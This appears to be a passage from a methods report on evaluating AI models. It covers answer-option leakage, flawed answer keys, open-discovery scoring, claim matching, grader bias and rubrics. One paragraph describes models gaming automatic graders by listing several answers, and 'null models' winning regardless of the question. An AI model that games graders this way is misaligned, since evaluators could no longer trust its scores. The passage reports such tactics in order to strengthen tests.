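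By 2026 the numbers from open-ended use were much larger. Mozilla credits Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with finding 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. That figure is hard to compare with a test score. Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox contains, so recall can't be calculated. The count alone also doesn't show how many false reports the model made, or how many of the 271 flaws an older model or ordinary testing tools would have found with the same effort.

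Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on the model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Mozilla's large count of discoveries is compatible with this, because it doesn't measure the model's advantage over other models. Measuring that advantage would take a comparison like the one between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with both models searching the same code on the same budget and someone checking every report.

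## Multiple choice, free response and open discovery in science tests

Most of the cybersecurity tests above missed real flaws that models had found. Science tests, by contrast, often overstate what models can do, because many use multiple choice and models usually score higher when they can see the possible answers than when they have to produce one. Free-response tests can understate it, because a wrong or incomplete answer key can reject a correct result.

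### What the options give away

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to answer from the options alone, and it beat random guessing by a wide margin on several widely used tests.

| Test | Content | Random guess | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Human exams in many subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level subjects | 10% | 34% |
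| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten and used GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong ones. Accuracy from the options alone, without the question, was slightly higher than on MMLU, even though the extra options should have made guessing harder. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by a model are easier to tell apart from the correct one.

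The figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it models use in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can see the question may also work out the answer without using the shortcut.

Answer options help even a model that tries to solve the problem. Chandak and colleagues found that models typically work out their own answer first and then look for it in the list. If it isn't there, they try again or check the options one by one. In free response, they would have submitted that first answer and got the question wrong.

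### The same questions without options

GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Chandak and colleagues asked people to judge which questions were specific enough to answer without the options and had only one correct answer. On the 126 questions that passed, accuracy dropped by over 20% across models when the options were removed, and the best models scored about 60%.

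Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also lose accuracy when the answer options are removed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 11 models on GPQA-Diamond questions in both formats, with a panel of models grading the free responses. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% without the options, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%.

Lucky guesses explain part of this. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest, its multiple-choice score will be

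*k* + (1 − *k*) / *n*

If a model guesses blindly among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 66% corresponds to knowing about 55% of the answers, and a score of 91% to knowing 88%. In free response, the models averaged 51% and the best score was 77%. Blind guessing could therefore account for about 11 points of the 15-point drop in the average score, but only 3 points of the 14-point drop in the best score. Strong models must have gained from the options in other ways, such as by ruling out implausible ones or noticing that their first answer wasn't listed.

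Some of the drop may also come from questions that depend on their answer options. A question that begins "Which of the following" may have many reasonable answers once the list is gone. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions for this reason. If the 2026 comparison included such questions, it would overstate how much the models' accuracy fell.

Multiple choice can also hide questions that no model can answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* looks at 79 questions that 18 models answered in free response. All 18 failed the same ten, while in multiple choice almost no question was missed by every model. Guessing would lead us to expect this, because if 18 models guess independently among four options, the chance that they all miss is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. The count of ten depends on the graders, however. It rises to 19 if all five graders must accept an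 answer, and falls to three if one is enough.

Scores also fall in subjects other than science when the answer options are removed. *ORQA* (2026) has 480 questions about knowledge people use in their jobs. Three leading models scored 78–80% with six options and 71–73% without them. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered questions about one day's news in both formats. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% in multiple choice and 70–71% in free response. Accuracy fell by 22% for GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, and by 11% for Gemini 3 Pro.

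The leading models stayed in the same order in both of these tests, so either format was enough to identify the best one. But Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed places between formats on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Some open-weight models fell sharply in free response, while small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Nano moved up.

Training can also raise multiple-choice scores without raising scores on open questions. Liu and colleagues put the same exam questions into four formats and gave GLM4-9B extra training on multiple-choice versions. Its multiple-choice score rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, but its score on open questions stayed at 26.6%. When they spread the same amount of training over all four formats, the open score rose to 30.7%. A developer who tracked only multiple-choice scores would have preferred the first kind of training.

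Multiple choice can also understate a model's ability. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared two ways of choosing between the same options, using 22 open-weight models. In the first, the model saw a lettered list and picked a letter. In the second, it saw only the question, and software measured the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with the second method. On HellaSwag, which asks how a short passage continues, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with the second method, so a test using only letters would have suggested that they could barely do the task.

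### Comparing formats question by question

A drop in average accuracy when answer options are removed shows that models do better with options overall. A tester has to compare the two formats question by question to find out whether a model's free answers include correct ones that multiple choice would miss.

Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, compared multiple choice with free response in a test of audio comprehension. They wrote 1,080 questions about recordings that last from ten minutes to over two hours, and asked each question in both formats, with four options in the multiple-choice version. Grader models scored the free answers from 0 to 1 against a list of points that a good answer should contain. The test doesn't measure scientific knowledge, but the same method would work for science questions.

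For five commercial models, the researchers paired each model's two answers to the same question. They counted a free answer as passing if it scored at least 0.8 and as failing if it scored 0.2 or less. The table shows the share of all pairs in each group.

| | Free answer passed | Free answer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice right | 21% | 19% |
| Multiple choice wrong | 6% | 15% |

In the remaining 39% of pairs, the free answer scored somewhere in between.

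Among the clear cases, the models were right in multiple choice for 40% of all pairs and passed in free response for 27%. Of those 27 points, 6 came from questions that the model got wrong in multiple choice, which is 22% of the passing free answers. The 13-point difference between the formats doesn't show these cases, because it would be the same if 13% of pairs had been right only in multiple choice and none only in free response. Multiple choice would then have caught everything that the models could answer freely.

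The news study describes multiple choice as an upper bound on accuracy. That may be true of a model's average score, but not of each question. A researcher who asked free-response questions only when a model had passed the multiple-choice version would miss the 6%.

Multiple choice can mislead a model. When one question asked for a summary, all five models gave the right answer in free response, but none chose it from the list, and four picked a more dramatic option. The models did better with multiple choice on a question about when a customer first spoke in a promotional recording. All five chose the correct time, 8 minutes 12 seconds, from four options. In free response, their answers ranged from 1:14 to 8:44, and none was within the five seconds the graders allowed. Two models quoted the customer's opening sentence correctly but gave the wrong time for it.

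The two formats have slightly different requirements, so the missing options can't explain every difference in results. In free response, an essential point has a weight of 1 and a supporting detail has a weight of 0.5. If a question has one essential point and two supporting details, an answer that gives only the essential point scores 1 out of 2, or 0.5, and falls in the middle group, even if it contains everything in the correct option. Most supporting details also require the right time for full credit.

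The 19% also includes some lucky guesses. The free answer failed in 34% of pairs, and blind guessing would give the right option in a quarter of those, or 8.5% of all pairs. Guessing could account for more than that, because GPT-5.4 got 40.9% of the multiple-choice questions right without hearing the recordings or reading a transcript, even after Huang and colleagues had used a model to filter out easily guessed questions. The 6% may include some chance variation too, since a model can choose the wrong option on one attempt and the right one on another.

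Even so, a right answer in multiple choice only weakly predicted how good the free answer would be. Free answers averaged 54% when the model had picked the right option and 34% when it hadn't. In a random pair of questions, one from each group, the question with the right multiple-choice answer would also have the better free answer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no connection.

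### Correct answers that the key rejects

Free response removes the hints in the answer options, but the tester still needs a correct answer to compare the response with. For hard science questions, the people who write the answer key can make mistakes that the model does not.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra with web search, solved 49 of them. At first, it appeared to have got several of these wrong. The researchers consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, all of Astra's answers to those problems were right. Each such error, left uncorrected, would have lowered the score by two percentage points.

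The disagreements were easy to spot because the answers were numbers. Physicists often express a result as a formula, which can take many equivalent forms. Chandra and colleagues didn't want to rely on a grader model to recognise them all, so they made the answers numerical. One expert's original question asked for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light in a solid. The final version added the particle's speed, the material's properties and two possible masses, and asked for the two resulting rates. An agent could use any method, but its final answer had to be specific numbers.

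Two people who work through a long calculation separately are unlikely to reach the same wrong number, so a match with the key is especially strong evidence here that the answer is right. When the agent's answer differs from the key, an automatic grader always marks the agent wrong, even if the key is wrong. Chandra and colleagues avoided this by asking the experts to look again, but the second look was not blind, and some of the experts had used AI tools for their original solutions.

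Numerical answers did not remove every ambiguity. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they changed the answer key to accept the agents' choices. A future agent could make another valid choice and still be marked wrong. Astra failed only one problem, which required finding an equation that produces a given curve. The researchers acknowledge that the intended solution involves some play on the terms in the question, so this failure isn't clear evidence of a limit in the agent's ability in physics.

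Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked for such errors in older tests. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol questions from four sets, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many fields. The model had up to five attempts at each question on some tests and only one on others. Physics PhD students then reviewed every question where all of the model's attempts were marked wrong, and decided what had gone wrong.

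| Test | Rejected questions | Flawed question or key | Correct answer misgraded | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Many of the grading errors were simple. In one PHYBench problem, the model had to find the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each with weight *P*. The answer key had √6*P*/18, and the model answered *P*/(3√6). These are equal, but the grading program compared how the formulas were written and gave no credit.

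Some of the answer keys were wrong. In one question from Humanity's Last Exam, the task was to find the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos *θ*. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either, but the key's answer was −√2. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct. In a PRISM-Physics question, the task was to find how long an electron took to reach a detector, but the question included no distance, speed or times. The model replied that there wasn't enough information to determine the answer, and the test marked this wrong because the key's answer was 33 nanoseconds. Like the required fields in *PhantomFill*, the format did not allow the correct response.

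In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse also found wrong answers in the chemistry and biology parts of Humanity's Last Exam, according to Ansari and colleagues, so the errors in the test's answer key are not limited to physics.

GPT-5.6-Sol didn't necessarily answer 238 of the 250 questions in the table correctly, because the reviewers put a case under "flawed question or key" whenever they found a flaw, whether or not the model's answer was right. A vague question may have no single right answer. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on the labels for 56, which a third review settled. In 13 of the disagreements about Humanity's Last Exam, one reviewer blamed the test and the other blamed the model, so the true number of model errors could be well above eight.

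The rise in scores after the audit may only reflect which questions were removed. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's average over four attempts rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of the 116 that remained. But the model had been marked wrong on all 86 removed questions during the audit. If it had also scored nothing on them in the original evaluation, removing them would have raised its score to about 82% with no change in its answers. The 78.7% measures performance on the remaining questions, not how many of the removed questions the model had solved. Nobody reviewed the questions it had passed, and some of those may also be flawed.

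The results for CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, are harder to explain by selection. GPT-5.6-Sol officially scored 32.3% on 70 problems. The official solutions are not public, so Ansari and colleagues had experts solve 56 of the problems, whether or not the model had got them right. Against the experts' solutions, and before anyone changed the wording of a problem, the model scored 82.6%. Even if it had failed all 14 other problems, it would have scored about 66% on the full set, twice the official score.

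Ansari and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences in evaluation. They can't tell which correct answers the official grader rejected, because it reports only totals. The model may also have had different tools in the two evaluations. Anthropic has collected expert corrections to 31 CritPt problems, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on Anthropic's corrected version, which also suggests that the original test understates what current models can do.

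Some of the remaining failures contain correct work that a single final answer can't show. One question asked for the sum of three numbers, called symmetry factors, that belong to particular diagrams in quantum physics. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. The answer deserves to fail, but someone who sees only the zero might conclude that the model could not work out the symmetry factors, which was presumably the hard part.

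### Open discovery

Testers can use an answer key only for questions someone has already asked. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in scientific work, after someone has chosen a theory and a question. To test the earlier stages, testers have to let the agent decide what to claim.

*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 tasks of this kind, built from published studies in ten fields. The agent receives data from a study and a neutral description of the research goal, but not the study's conclusions or methods. It analyses the data and reports any discoveries it infers from them. A grader model scores each claimed discovery on 29 items, giving full, half or no credit for each item. The items fall into six groups, and the table shows the range of average scores for four agents.

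| What the grader looks for | Points available | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
| A traceable path from the data to the claim | 45 | 78–81% |
| A result that survives changes in sample or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls and tests of other explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Support from independent data | 10 | 0–0.4% |
| Something new compared with earlier literature | 10 | 83–87% |
| An observation that could refute the claim | 5 | 29–33% |

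None of these groups requires a positive result. Suppose the data contain a spike that looks like a new physical effect. An agent shows that the spike vanishes when values between the measurements are estimated with another method, and concludes that there is no such effect in the data. The agent can earn points here for a traceable analysis and for checking another explanation, just as it could for a positive claim. It would earn none on a test whose key listed only the study's positive findings.

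An agent also gets credit for stating the conditions under which its conclusion holds, and a previously unknown limit on that scope can count as a new finding. Most of the few points that the agents earned for robustness came from such statements.

One of the actual tasks resembles the spike example. It contains measurements of how long electrons take to leave an atom or molecule after light hits it, and the curves have extreme spikes. An agent can find out whether the spikes are real by comparing interpolation methods. The four agents scored between 50.9 and 59.9 on this task, below or close to their usual scores.

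The score for a whole task is

0.6 × *S*₁ + 0.2 × *S*₂ + *B* + *T* − *F*

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scores of the agent's two best distinct discoveries, each out of 100. *B* adds up to 10 points for the number of distinct discoveries that score at least 40. *T* adds up to 10 points for matching two findings from the original study, which the agent never sees. *F* subtracts 5 points for each claim that the agent's own results or a recalculation clearly contradict, up to a total of 10 points.

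For example, suppose an agent's two best discoveries score 60 and 50, three of its discoveries are above the threshold, and it fully matches one hidden finding. It gets 36 + 10 + 8 + 5 = 59 points. The hidden findings work as a small answer key, but an agent that matches neither can still score 90. An agent that happens to state a hidden finding with little evidence gains at most 5 points for the match.

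This formula measures the quality of an agent's best claims better than it measures the agent's precision. A weak claim outside the top two does not lower the score unless the results contradict it, so an agent can add doubtful claims at little risk. Recall beyond the two hidden findings is unknown.

Of the four agents, Claude Code averaged 60.3 points, OpenScience 59.0, Codex CLI 58.8 and DeepSeek Harness 58.4. *TruthInsightBench* compares each pair of agents task by task, so that differences in task difficulty don't distort the result. The lowest p-value was 0.118, for Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness. If those two agents were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 12% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

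A result like this can simply mean that a test has too few tasks to detect a difference. *TruthInsightBench* therefore also reports whether the data rule out a difference of more than four points, a margin fixed in advance. The data ruled out a difference that large for all six pairs. For Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness, the 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.06 to 3.79 points. The ranking is uncertain, but any difference in average score between these agents is probably small.

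The main reason is probably that all four agents ran on the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode off. They differed only in the software around the model, such as how it divides up a task and uses tools. All four also earned most of the points for traceable evidence and novelty, but only about 5 of the 45 points in the other four groups.

The agents differed by as much as 25.5 points on individual tasks, but none was consistently ahead. Each came first, or tied for first, on 8 to 13 tasks. Since each agent attempted each task only once, the experiment can't show how many of these differences would reappear in a second run. Because the experiment used only one model, it also can't show whether the test would separate a strong model from a weak one.

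Even a test this open has an answer schema, because its 29 items determine what counts as good evidence. The points for independent data, for example, are hard to earn on tasks that come with a single dataset and no natural way to set part of it aside for checking. On other tasks, the agents could have set data aside but rarely did. A single session also can't prove that an agent chose its criteria before it looked at the results. The near-zero scores therefore reflect both a real weakness of the agents and a limit of the test.

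The scores also depend on one grader model, GLM-5.1, which ran in a compressed version without its thinking mode. Nobody has yet compared its scores with human experts' judgments. Such a comparison would matter most for novelty, where the agents earned 83–87% of the points, because the grader has to know what scientists had published before the original study.

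## Matching free answers to known answers

Several of the tests above used a grader model to decide whether a free answer agreed with the answer key. The tester also has to decide what counts as one claim, how much credit to give a vague claim and how to handle repeated claims. Each of these choices can change the score of the same answer.

### From prose to precision and recall

In a made-up example, the key for the hook-turn comment has four entries: the writer lives in Melbourne, drives to work, passes through the city centre and travels at rush hour. A model replies that the writer lives in Australia and drives to work through the city centre. It adds that he is a man in his thirties who commutes by car.

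| Claim in the reply | Entry in the key | Credit towards recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Australia | Lives in Melbourne | 0.5 |
| Drives to work | Drives to work | 1 |
| Passes through the city centre | Passes through the city centre | 1 |
| Is a man | None | 0 |
| Is in his thirties | None | 0 |
| Commutes by car | Drives to work, already matched | Removed |

The tester splits the reply into six claims and compares each with the key. "Australia" is true but less specific than "Melbourne", so it gets half credit for that entry. "Commutes by car" repeats an earlier claim, so the tester removes it. The reply covers 2.5 of the four entries in the key, so recall is 63%. Three of the five remaining claims match the key, including "Australia", which counts in full here because it is true, so precision is 60%. The other two count as errors, although either could be true.

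These scores depend on the scoring rules. Without partial credit, recall would be 50%. If the tester kept the repeated claim, recall would rise to 88% and precision to 67%. If "a man in his thirties" counted as one claim instead of two, precision would be 75%.

In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) used claim splitting to look for factual errors in models' answers to 282 questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families. They broke each answer into single factual statements, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked with web search. A statement counted as an error only if both models rejected it. Compared with a manual review of 100 answers, the procedure had a false-alarm rate of 5.8% and a miss rate of 3.2%.

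Their main measure is the share of answers with at least one error, which rises with the length of the answers. If every statement had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of answers with ten statements would contain an error, compared with 39% of answers with fifty. Zhao and colleagues also report the share of false statements, which doesn't rise just because answers are longer.

Some systems need an extra step before anyone can count their claims. In the penetration-testing study, the agent PentAGI wrote a single long report, so Conde and colleagues had one model extract the separate findings and another check that the report supported each one.

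The grader's instructions determine how close a match must be. Chandak and colleagues told theirs to accept any answer that contains at least as much information as the reference, whatever the wording, and to allow numbers to differ by less than 1%. Under this rule, "Labrador" matches a reference answer of "dog", but an answer less specific than the reference is rejected. Conde and colleagues asked whether a report and an entry in the key describe the same security flaw. They point out that the key's wording matters too. If an entry is too general, the grader can't tell whether a report describes that flaw or only one of the same type. If it is too specific, the grader may reject an agent that found the flaw by another route.

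### One success per flaw

Conde and colleagues first let the grader match a report to several flaws, because the descriptions may be too vague for a firm decision. They then pair each report with at most one flaw and each flaw with at most one report. Suppose an agent submits three reports, where report A could describe flaw 1 or flaw 2, and reports B and C could describe only flaw 1.

| Report | Flaws it could describe | If A takes flaw 1 | Best assignment |
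|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or 2 | Flaw 1 | Flaw 2 |
| B | 1 | Duplicate | Flaw 1 |
| C | 1 | Duplicate | Duplicate |

A program that worked down the list might give flaw 1 to A. That would leave B and C with no flaw to match and flaw 2 with no report, so the agent would have one success. The best assignment gives flaw 2 to A and flaw 1 to either B or C, which produces two successes and one duplicate. Conde and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the pairing with the most successes.

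If the key contains only these two flaws, the better assignment raises recall from 50% to 100%. Precision is 67% if the tester counts the duplicate, C, as a false report and 100% if the tester leaves it out. Conde and colleagues' definition of a false positive would include C, but they counted duplicates separately when they tested the method.

The best assignment also resolves ambiguous reports in the agent's favor. Report A may be a vague third description of flaw 1, in which case the agent gets credit for flaw 2 without having found it. Some apparent duplicates may not be repeats. Conde and colleagues warn that unclear reports or a badly written key can produce them.

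To check the method, security researchers reviewed reports from the experiments and selected 25 true ones, each about a different flaw, and 25 false ones. Four fairly cheap models each graded the set three times. Conde and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 Mini, which made about one mistake per run, labelling a true report as a duplicate.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. One error in 50 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10% even if the reports were a random sample. They weren't, and the selection may have left out unclear cases. No two of the 25 true reports described the same flaw, so the check shows that the method rarely mislabels true reports as duplicates, but not whether it catches real duplicates. Conde and colleagues also picked the grader for its results on these 50 reports, so it may do worse on new ones.

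Counting successes gives every flaw equal weight. Conde and colleagues therefore also assign each flaw points for severity, from 3 for a minor flaw to 50 for a critical one.

### Graders with and without a reference answer

A grader that sees a reference answer only has to compare two answers. A grader without a reference has to know or work out the correct answer itself. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition maths questions. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions, and a rule-based program supplied the correct marks for its answers.

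They measured agreement with Scott's π, which allows for agreement by chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Correcting for chance matters because a useless grader can have high raw agreement. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that accepts every answer has 70% raw agreement with the correct marks but a π of about −0.18.

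| How the answers were marked | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the question | 0.26 |

With the reference answer, Qwen3-1.7B did much better than DeepSeek-V3 did without it, although DeepSeek-V3 is about 400 times as large.

Chandak and colleagues then used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, where many answers are in words and no program can mark them. Two of the researchers graded about 800 responses from each test. On the questions that both considered specific enough and limited to one correct answer, recent grader models given a reference answer agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Graders without a reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest one's errors were accepting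 answers that the humans had rejected.

The comparison favours graders with a reference, because the humans also marked responses by comparing them with it. If the reference was wrong, a human and a grader model could agree on the wrong mark. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found that grading against references alone was mostly too strict. Chandak and colleagues' graders without a reference were mostly too lenient, so a tester who uses both methods and looks at the disagreements may find errors of both kinds.

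A reference answer doesn't help with every task. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, infinitely many answers are correct, and checking for a loop is easier than comparing the network with a reference network. Chandak and colleagues' results don't apply to questions with several different correct answers unless the answer key lists them.

### Bias, inconsistency and manipulation

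Testers often check a grader by running it again to see whether the marks change. *Rubricon* (2026) did this with GPT-5 mini, which judged whether answers met criteria written by experts. Its judgments agreed 97.2% of the time across eight runs. This shows that the grader is stable, but it could still be making the same mistakes in every run.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 grader models in *Reliability without Validity* and found some that were consistent but biased. In one task, graders chose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were very consistent across repeated runs, with reliability above 0.95 out of 1. But Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 63%, where an unbiased grader would choose each position equally often. Matching a single answer to a key doesn't involve this choice, so the bias may not carry over, but a grader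 can still be consistent without being accurate.

Norman and colleagues also show how much raw agreement can overstate a grader's match with human judgments. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human preferences 84.9% of the time on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, but its Cohen's κ was only 0.511. Cohen's κ has the same form as Scott's π but calculates chance agreement slightly differently. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 84.9% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a κ of about 0.70. The raw figure leaves out cases that the humans called a tie, and κ may include them.

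A grader that does well on one test may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness instead of preference. A tester who wants to use a grader to mark privacy inferences or security reports therefore needs to check it on that material.

Graders also differ in how strict they are. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, two models tracked human scores equally well but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. An upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Averaging repeated marks made them more stable but no more accurate. Adjusting a grader's scores using human marks on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that this kind of adjustment could remove.

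*Autorubric* (2026) found a similar difference when Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same 2,793 cases. They disagreed on 600, and Gemini was more lenient in 75% of those. They also agreed least about the best of the three systems they graded, so the choice of grader may especially affect comparisons between strong systems.

Using several graders can help, but they may share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. Liu and colleagues used a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade their open exam questions. Their automatic scoring agreed with human marks on 95.33% of 200 sampled responses. That figure includes multiple-choice and true/false answers, most of which are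 marked by simple rules, so agreement on free answers alone may be lower.

A model can also exploit a grader, for example by giving several answers in the hope that one matches. Chandak and colleagues' instructions allow an answer to contain extra possibilities, so "Melbourne or Sydney" might pass when the reference is "Melbourne". They didn't test such tactics, but they cite a 2025 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which found that "null models", programs that ignore the question and always give the same output, can achieve high win rates with automatic graders. Those graders choose between two answers, and having a reference answer should make the trick harder. A tester can reduce the risk from multiple answers by requiring one final answer, or by counting each alternative as a separate claim so that wrong ones lower precision.

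### Rubrics

Many questions have no single reference answer. Someone who asks how to manage a relative's pain needs several pieces of advice, and good answers can differ. Testers often score answers to such questions with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising the family to call the care team, 3 for explaining the main types of medicine and 2 for mentioning side effects, and deducts 4 for recommending a dose. An answer that earns the 5 and the 2 but also recommends a dose scores 3 out of 10.

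Writing good rubrics takes a lot of expert time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench. *PanCanBench* has 3,130 criteria. For each question, two doctors training in cancer care each wrote a rubric independently. Models then polished and merged the two rubrics, and a third doctor made the final selection.

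GPT-5 graded the answers. To check its grading, Zhao and colleagues had two of the doctors independently apply 424 criteria from 40 questions. GPT-5 agreed with the doctors (average κ = 0.528) about as well as they agreed with each other (κ = 0.518), but both figures are only moderate. The doctors often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, and we can't tell from this check who was right.

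Agreement was higher in *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a test of financial reports. Three analysts and three models each judged 4,052 cases. The average κ was 0.694 between a model and an analyst, and 0.622 between two analysts.

A rubric's criteria form an answer schema, like the 29 items in *TruthInsightBench*. If no criterion mentions a useful, correct warning or a false statement, it doesn't affect the score. In *PanCanBench*, Llama-3.1-8B described the chemotherapy drug Abraxane as a targeted therapy, a mistake the rubric didn't cover. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the other OpenAI models tested. Because the rubric can miss such errors, Zhao and colleagues also checked the individual statements.

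What a rubric covers depends on who writes it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for the same tasks. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and those for the same task differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the doctors' rubrics with ones written by GPT-5, scores rose by an average of 17.9 points, although the models' ranking stayed much the same. Equally good answers may therefore score 80% on one rubric and 62% on another.

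Gaps in a rubric can be hard to see until someone applies it to different answers. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of a request to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric requires the new column, correct totals and no changes elsewhere. An attempt that uses formulas gets full marks, but so does one that pastes in the same numbers, which won't update if the data change. A third attempt uses correct formulas but changes the style of a heading on another sheet, and it is unclear how serious that is. Comparing such attempts lets the tester decide whether to add a criterion or make one clearer.

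Efforts to make grading more consistent can narrow a rubric further. *FinResearchBench II* uses unanimous agreement among the three models to decide which criteria to keep. The models disagreed on 616 cases. The analysts also disagreed on 371 of these, but were unanimous on the other 245. Dropping criteria because models disagree about them could therefore remove some that experts apply without difficulty.

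The weights can also be wrong. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 play a panel of five experts and judge which criteria in expert-written rubrics were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. This may reflect the model's judgment as much as mistakes by the experts who wrote the rubrics.

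### Correcting a score for grader error

If a tester knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, the tester can adjust the overall score. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The grader's accepted answers include correct ones that it recognised and incorrect ones that it let through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

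Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to grader models.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 accepts 40% of a model's answers. The estimated share of correct answers is (0.40 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. Out of 300 answers, about 100 would be correct, and the grader would accept 90 of them. It would also accept 30 of the 200 incorrect ones, for a total of 120, or 40%.

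With these error rates, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 60% and too low when it is above 60%. Grader error can therefore make a weak model and a strong model look more alike than they are.

A tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also marked. Suppose the 40% comes from 1,000 answers, and the error rates come from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives 33% plus or minus about 8 percentage points. A tester who ignored grader error would report 40% plus or minus 3 points, a range that doesn't include 33%.

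It may be better to use the human marks directly. If people marked 200 randomly chosen answers from the same model, the margin would be about 6.5 points, compared with 8 for the corrected grader. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, its corrected margin would fall to about 5 points, making it the better choice. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on human preferences between chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough to beat using the same number of human marks directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

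The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add to 1, because the formula then divides by zero. Such a grader accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, so its marks contain no information about the true rate. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the estimates can change the result greatly.

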